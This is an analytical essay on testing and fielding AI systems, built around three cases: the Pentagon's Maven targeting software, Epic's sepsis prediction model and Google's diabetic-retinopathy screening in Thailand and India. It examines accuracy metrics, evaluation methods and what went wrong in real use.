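On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record by the end of September. This status brings more stable funding and a named office in charge. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that his four-page memo contains almost two dozen instructions. These include moving the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's chief AI office, transferring the contracts to an existing Army agreement and making the research and engineering department responsible for authorising the system to operate.

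Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". DefenseScoop's account mentions no accuracy target, test date or independent tester. It reports that officials should adjust the timeline if any transition task would interfere with delivering Maven to its users. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, called the schedule aggressive for a programme that had grown so fast, but thought Maven was growing because people liked it. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

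By the time of the order, DOT&E had much less capacity to check such a system. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The office was back up to 45 civilian posts by January 2026.

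GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with such a shortfall.

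Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, although DOT&E set up new cyber and space units. It also reports that in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes on the rapid "middle tier of acquisition" route. According to an August letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the department had still not provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

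### The Minab school strike

The United States relied on Maven from the start of its war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

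The findings reported so far mainly concern outdated records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

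Whether AI contributed is less clear. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped select the school. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, and pointed to outdated data that people had fed into Maven. Klare, citing a preliminary Central Command assessment, reports that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear.

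These accounts can all be true. People may have left an outdated entry in the database, and software may then have passed it on or given it a high priority. None of the accounts describes a recognition model mistaking the school for a military building. More accurate image recognition might not have helped, because the building was still there and only its use had changed. The target record was once correct but became dangerous when it went out of date, which can also happen to a test result.

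Maven's speed may also leave people too little time to notice such errors. Manson argues that the ability to cross-check is eroding, and one officer told her that he had approved the software's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions without checking them, may have played a part at Minab, but the published findings don't establish this. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. However, many teams work at once, and Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, so the average is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on the Minab target. It is also unknown whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

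### The DASH planning exercises

The Air Force has tested AI on a later step, in which officers decide how to attack a target they have already identified. In 2025 it ran a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes.

The second experiment, held near Las Vegas that summer, was less reassuring. Six industry teams and one Air Force team watched human crews at work and had two weeks to build tools that match aircraft and weapons to targets. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff needed about 16 minutes for three. The software was about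 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans would not have worked.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the effort, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A plan might include a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A reviewer needs to know both the weapon and the weather forecast to catch this subtle mistake. Claude did not say how many plans had such faults. An official press release a few days earlier was much more upbeat, saying that the experiment "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

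The 400-fold figure also excludes the time needed to check the plans. If an officer took two minutes per plan, checking three would take about six minutes and checking all ten would take 20. Three checked plans would still be faster than the human staff's 16 minutes, but by a factor of less than three. If the first three plans contained errors, the advantage would shrink further.

The general expected better results with more development time, and said a system for real use would take longer than two weeks to build. The first two experiments used different tasks and tools, so the difference in their results doesn't show that the technology got worse. For the same reason, a good result in one experiment is limited evidence about the next tool. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle management programmes, has argued for limiting AI to narrow tasks, in which operators still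 have a fairly good sense of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

### Fielding early or testing first

Much of the case for fielding early rests on Maven's history. The software improved in Somalia because operators used it and a contractor helped them make it useful. In Ukraine, the best training images were of a Russian column that did not exist until the invasion began. A longer test programme at home would probably have missed the problems found in both places, since its designers could not have known which objects and weather to include.

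Delay can also lead to deaths. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved, and a member of its team later claimed that the victims would have survived if the military had put AI on its drone video sooner. Nobody can verify this, but human analysts also make fatal mistakes, and waiting for a perfect system leaves the existing error rate in place. Hegseth has argued more generally that the Pentagon should accept more risk when it buys weapons so that troops face less in combat.

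The main weakness of learning in use is that it corrects only the errors somebody notices. An operator watching drone video can see that the software has labelled a rock as a truck. But a tank the software misses may go unnoticed, and a strike on the wrong building is recorded as an error only if someone investigates it. Politico reported in early 2026 that Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, which makes such errors harder to find. Popularity with users is weak evidence of accuracy, because users can like a tool for its speed and convenience even when its output is wrong.

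Frequent updates make the problem worse. Overnight retraining may have been the right choice in Ukraine, but it left little time to check whether a model that had improved on tanks in snow had become worse at something else. A thorough test before fielding is also less useful once a new version replaces the one tested. Rerunning a fixed set of test images after every update would catch some of these losses in performance with little effort.

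How much testing a system should have before it is fielded depends on the consequences of an error. Manson reports that US planners might accept weaker recognition in a declared war zone at sea, where they expect few civilian ships, than in a city. By the same reasoning, fielding early software with little testing was defensible when it only drew an analyst's attention to part of a video, because a false alarm wasted a few seconds. This is much harder to defend for a system that helps produce thousands of targets a day, for which the Pentagon has published no error rate.

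DOT&E's annual report proposes a way to combine the two approaches. The office wants to collect data from the early use of new systems and build diagnostics into their software, so that faults show up sooner. For Maven, this could mean recording which detections analysts rejected and what was later found at each location. Someone outside the programme would then have to analyse those records, but DOT&E now has about a third of the civilian posts it had in early 2025.

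## The Epic Sepsis Model in hospitals

Maven's errors are hard to count because few people ever learn what was at the locations it flagged. Hospitals keep better records. A patient's chart shows the warnings, the treatments and whether the patient developed the predicted illness, so researchers can check a prediction model long after a hospital has started using it. They have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

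Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Doctors often struggle to recognise it in time. Karandeep Singh, who studied the model at the University of Michigan, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain a patient had sepsis only after the fact, and that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear".

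Sepsis alert software reads vital signs, laboratory results and other data from the electronic health record, and updates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software warns a nurse or doctor. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems, which released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which Epic had built on more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

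### Measuring the accuracy of an alert

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first prominent independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model. It examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
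|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, which here was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't trigger one, which was 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Overall accuracy is much less informative, because the model was right about 80% of these hospitalisations, while software that never raised an alert would have been right about 93%.

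Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, since a lower one catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

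### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. With a higher threshold, doctors and nurses would see fewer false alarms.

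This is a reasonable point about the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The model missed 67% of cases at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, and it would have missed more at a higher one. Tuning would have had a limited effect because version 1 used a formula with fixed weights.

Epic and the researchers cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic said the model would probably have identified these patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers stressed that they were only 7% of all the patients with sepsis. Both statements are correct. Reaching those patients would have taken 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long staff need to check an alert and what other work they would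 put off.

### What counts as sepsis

Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Developers train and test a model against labels, the answers they treat as correct for each patient. Epic took its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which also require signs of organ dysfunction.

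Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same illness may count as sepsis in one place and not in another. Cases that clinicians never recognise are also unlikely to be billed as sepsis, so a test based on billing codes doesn't count them as misses. Dutta and colleagues report that another research group, which also identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. This matches the top of Epic's range, so an outside group could reproduce Epic's result using a similar definition.

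The definition of sepsis still matters for version 2 of the model. Dutta and colleagues tested this version under three standard definitions, using 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals.

| Definition | Cases of sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's hospital quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| CDC surveillance definition | 3,881 | 0.85 |

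Every row covers the same patients and software. A hospital that reads only one figure could therefore be too optimistic or pessimistic about the model, depending on which patients it wants to find.

### Predictions made after treatment began

Epic also used antibiotic orders as an input to version 1. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics, the model's score passes the alert threshold a few minutes later, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at three. A test that accepts any alert before three o'clock would count this as a successful early warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs already contain part of the answer.

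*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The study counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that a clinician had begun to act. It then scored version 1 three times, with a stricter cut-off each time.

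| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria were met and before a clinician acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Under the strictest cut-off, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its predictive value was about what staff would get by choosing patients at random, since 4.9% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. The strictest cut-off is also the most relevant of the three tests for an early warning system, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had acted before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

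Epic's model also had less information early in a stay, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't prove that it was merely copying doctors. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on record when treatment or testing began, and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, the lack of early data accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost, and reliance on clinicians' decisions may account for much of the rest.

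The difference between the first two rows is more relevant to the dispute with Epic. At one hospital, with the same software and the same definition of sepsis, changing which predictions were counted lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.62. That drop is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Much of the gap therefore probably existed before any hospital switched the model on, because Epic had tested it on an easier task than the one clinicians needed help with.

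### Differences between hospitals

Version 1 also performed better at some hospitals than at others, a case of distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

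The model's measured accuracy also depends on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. When sepsis had to occur within six hours of the alert, version 1 had a sensitivity of 15% and a predictive value of 8%. When sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counted, the same alerts had a sensitivity of 41% and a predictive value of 31%. But the longer window also counted late alerts as correct. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

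### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the fixed formula with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of simple decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals could now tune the model on data from their own past patients. Epic also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, and a spokesperson quoted by the AI Incident Database said doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped the company choose it.

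Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The study used the scores the model produced in live use, starting immediately after each system switched over. All four systems had tuned the model before switching. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed a large academic hospital, Emory six hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth a hospital in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

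| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Epic's own tests of version 2 had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results roughly agreed with the developer's. One likely reason is that Epic and the researchers both used Sepsis-3. The tuning probably helped too, but the study can't show how much because no site ran an untuned copy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an untuned copy at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.86.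 The patients differed, so the comparison is rough, but the untuned model did not fail at a new site. Alert thresholds are harder to transfer, since the same sensitivity corresponded to a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

Version 1 ran silently alongside, calculating scores but showing no alerts. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and its predictive value at 60% sensitivity ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site. Its performance also dropped little when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues similarly found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they excluded predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Leakage therefore seems to be a much smaller problem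 in version 2, but it may not be solved.

The new results also have weaknesses. The researchers applied Sepsis-3 in a way that counts a patient as a case only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so the study still leaves out untreated sepsis. Live alerts could also have prompted those orders, making the predictions look more accurate. Wong and colleagues thought any such effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1.

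The study also excluded some patients who developed sepsis soon after they arrived, because on Epic's advice it ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases if the excluded ones count as missed (0.60 × 0.70). Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert.

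By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live predictions, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. The good results for version 2 give those organisations a reason to upgrade, but don't apply to the version 1 alerts their staff still see.

### Why most alerts are false

Even with version 2, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not develop sepsis. This is mainly because sepsis is rare. If *p* is the share of patients who have it, then

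Predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who trigger a correct alert, and the denominator adds those who trigger a false one. For Michigan, this gives (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876, or about 0.13. Out of 10,000 patients, 410 would have sepsis, and 246 of them would trigger an alert, as would 1,630 patients without sepsis.

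For Oregon, the calculation is (0.60 × 0.064) / (0.60 × 0.064 + 0.12 × 0.936) = 0.0384 / 0.1507, or about 0.25. The published figure is 0.26, and the difference comes from rounding. If Michigan had kept its own specificity but had Oregon's rate of sepsis, its predictive value would have been 0.19. So about half of Oregon's advantage comes from its higher rate of sepsis, and the rest from the model's better specificity there. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four but a lower predictive value than Oregon, because only 1.8% of its encounters involved sepsis.

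Predictive value alone can also hide an improvement. At Michigan, version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for version 1 in the 2021 study, with the same specificity. Predictive value rose only from 12% to 13% because sepsis was less common in the newer data, at 4.1% of encounters instead of 6.6%. By the formula, version 2's predictive value would have been about 20% at the older rate. The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different groups of patients, so this is only a rough comparison.

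### Scoring each patient or each prediction

In all the figures for version 2 so far, a patient's whole stay counts as one test. A patient who developed sepsis is considered correctly flagged if the score reached the threshold at any time before sepsis began. Researchers can instead judge each prediction separately by checking whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

Suppose ten patients each reach the threshold five times, and one of them develops sepsis. The predictive value per patient is 1 in 10, or 10%. If only two of that patient's five high scores came in the 12 hours before sepsis, the predictive value per prediction is 2 in 50, or 4%. The table shows the same effect in the real results. Wong and colleagues looked 12 hours ahead, and Tuttle and colleagues looked eight hours ahead.

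| Site | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction | Predictive value per patient | Predictive value per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (tuned) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% | 3% |
| Oregon (tuned) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 26% | 4% |
| Boston area (untuned) | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 4% |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring per patient overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which left out any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. However, scoring per prediction can understate performance. With a 12-hour window, for example, it counts a warning 13 hours before sepsis as false. The unusually low 0.62 may also be partly due to the method, which calculates performance separately for each hour after admission and then averages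 the results.

Whether to score the model per patient or per prediction depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If a high score puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, scoring per patient is fair. If every high score interrupts a nurse, scoring per prediction is closer to the nurse's experience. At the Boston hospitals, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one when scored per prediction, compared with about six when scored per patient.

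Hospitals often reduce interruptions by muting further alerts about a patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were false. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence a later, correct warning about the same patient. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the model with muting on, because its staff will use it that way.

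### Sepsis Watch at a new site

A model can also keep its performance when it moves to a new hospital. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes early tests of Sepsis Watch, a model that researchers at Duke University developed. They trained and first tested it on 42,979 admissions to Duke's main hospital in 2014 and 2015, and it predicted sepsis within the next four hours with an AUROC of 0.88. Its performance generally improved when they tested it on 39,786 encounters at the same hospital in 2018, including emergency patients who were never admitted, whom a planned live version would also have to handle.

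Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, gave Sepsis Watch a harder test at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They ran the model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. One possible reason it performed well is that the Duke team had defined sepsis by clinical data from the start, and had tested the model on a later period and a broader group of patients before it was tested at Summa.

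The higher figures don't show that Sepsis Watch works better in Ohio than at Duke, because emergency departments see many people with minor problems, and any reasonable model can rank them below someone who is seriously ill. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024) describes a retrospective test that covered only the first 36 hours of each encounter. Several of its authors had written software licensed to a company whose staff took part in the study. Sepsis Watch uses medication data, and its definition of sepsis requires a blood culture order, so it could have a leakage problem like the one in Epic's version 1. The Ohio results are good evidence that Sepsis Watch's ranking of patients carries over to a new site, but weaker evidence that it would warn doctors of sepsis they don't already suspect.

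### Effects on treatment and survival

Hospitals buy sepsis alerts to get patients treated sooner and save lives, but AUROC measures neither. Epic made a similar point when the before-treatment study of version 1 came out in 2024. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson said that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had reported better patient outcomes.

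This is a serious argument, because even a late alert could help if it makes a busy team act on a suspicion faster. But the evidence is mixed. A randomised study at MetroHealth reported that patients received antibiotics earlier when emergency department warnings went to pharmacists as well as clinicians. Epic promoted that study in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

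Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting that Epic's model reduces deaths. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even without better treatment. Neither of the large 2026 studies of version 2 measured whether its alerts reduce deaths.

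## Google's eye-screening system in Thailand and India

Google's eye-screening system needs a new photograph of each patient's retina, unlike Epic's sepsis model, which runs on data that hospitals already collect and so can nearly always produce a score. If the photograph is poor, Google's system gives no diagnosis. When Google took the system into Thai clinics, much of the trouble came from these missing results.

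### Screening from retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors look for signs such as blocked or leaking blood vessels and grade the disease as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. They also look for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, and that laser treatment and injections greatly reduce this risk.

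Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, who may take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's software was meant to give an answer within ten minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic.

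The laboratory results were good enough to justify a field trial. In a 2016 test on 9,963 images from the United States, the software had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% for disease that needs a referral. A lower threshold raised sensitivity to 97.5% and reduced specificity to 93.4%. The software did equally well on images from Thailand's own screening programme, with a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 95.6% for moderate or worse disease. But *Deep learning versus human graders* analysed 25,326 "gradable" images, meaning those clear enough for a diagnosis, so it couldn't show how often a Thai clinic would produce such an image.

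### Eleven Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied what happened when nurses used the software. Over eight months they regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they watched eye screenings and interviewed the nurses. A separate study measured the software's accuracy at the same time, with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

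The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The software's designers had set a minimum image quality to keep diagnoses accurate. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and some images were blurred or had dark areas.

The share of patients affected was probably higher than the share of images rejected, because each patient has two eyes. If the software rejects 20% of images and poor images occur independently, the chance that at least one of a patient's two images is rejected is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If the same patients tend to have two poor images, the figure is closer to 20%.

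Nurses sometimes tried to retake or edit a rejected image. Okolo (2020) points out in *AI in the "Real World"* that this lengthened visits for staff who already had too many patients. The software ran on remote servers, so the internet connection caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At that speed, a clinic that sends two images per patient, one after the other, can screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour, even if every image is good. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

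At first, the study's rules automatically referred patients with ungradable images to an ophthalmologist. Patients had to go to another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the trip was unnecessary. In response, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists first reviewed ungradable images along with the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

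None of these problems involved a wrong diagnosis from a clear image. The laboratory tests had measured how well the software agreed with specialists once it had a usable image. Screening in the clinics also depended on how often nurses could take a usable image, how quickly the result came back and whether the patient could travel. Two of the six changes between demonstrator and fielded system, those in inputs and workflow, were enough to cause these problems.

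Rejecting doubtful images was still defensible, because a patient who is wrongly cleared can lose their sight, while an unnecessary referral means losing a day's work. When the software worked, nurses could identify a positive case immediately. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Okolo argues that the researchers should have studied the clinics' workflow before they deployed the software. That might have prevented some of the disruption, but the supervised trial at 11 clinics found problems at a fairly small scale that would have been much worse across a national programme.

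### Accuracy in routine screening

The accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), tested the software at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave results during the patient's visit, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure.

Brant and colleagues then examined the software's performance in India, where it had screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. They drew a random sample of images about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. The team included staff of Google and its sister company Verily, which developed the software together, and doctors from Aravind Eye Hospital, which used it.

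| | Thailand (2022) | India (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 7,651 | 4,537 |
| Sites | 9 | 45 |
| Reference standard | Panel of three US retina specialists | Agreement among three US ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 |
| Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Specificity for sight-threatening disease | 95.4% | 94.9% |

Sight-threatening disease here means severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema. In the Indian study, sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy alone was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%.

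These are good results from working clinics. In Thailand, the regional specialists who checked the images had a sensitivity of 84.8%, lower than the software's, and a specificity of 95.5%, almost the same. However, the Thai estimate of the software's sensitivity is less precise than you would expect from the number of patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 87.1% to 95.0%, about as wide as that from a simple random sample of 200 patients with the disease.

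The reference standard also has limits. In India the ophthalmologists judged macular oedema from the same kind of photograph that the software used, although cross-sectional scans of the retina detect it better. The cameras covered only part of the retina, so disease near its edge could look milder than it was. The software and the experts can agree and both be wrong if a photograph doesn't show the damage.

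### Counting ungradable images

The Indian sensitivity and specificity cover only gradable images. The software could not grade 947 of the 4,537 images for retinopathy (20.9%), about the same share as in the Thai clinics, even though staff could take up to three photographs per eye and, if all of them failed, widen the pupil with eye drops. The ophthalmologists could not grade 596 (13.1%), so they could read at least 351 images that the software rejected. This supports the Thai nurses' complaint that some rejections were unnecessary.

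If rejected images count as misses, the published counts imply that the software's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease falls from 97.0% to roughly 89%. The ophthalmologists found such disease in 146 images, and the software graded four of these as moderate. Four misses at a sensitivity of 97.0% imply that it graded about 134 of the images and rejected about 12. It therefore identified about 130 of the 146 as severe or proliferative.

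The ophthalmologists graded 3,795 images as having no severe or proliferative disease. The software rejected at least 339 of these (351 − 12) and wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the remaining 3,456, or 124. If rejections count as positive results, at least 463 of the 3,795 images were false alarms, so specificity was at most 88%.

| Treatment of rejected images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
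| Left out, as published | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Counted as negative | About 89% | About 97% |
| Counted as positive | About 97% | At most 88% |

The last row is closest to how the programme worked, because the programme referred patients with ungradable images. It also referred those with moderate disease, which caught the four cases that the software had graded too low. It therefore referred all 146 patients, and Brant and colleagues report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. By the 3/*n* rule, zero misses among 146 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%.

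This safety came with many extra referrals. Under the programme's rules, at least 1,621 of the 4,537 images (36%) called for a referral, 947 of them because the software could not grade the image. The true number of referrals may have been lower if staff later retook some of the sampled images successfully. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that ungradable images impose significant costs on patients and health systems. They say the quality threshold was set to favour accurate diagnosis and that each institution could in principle adjust it. A stricter threshold can improve the published accuracy simply by removing difficult images from the calculation.

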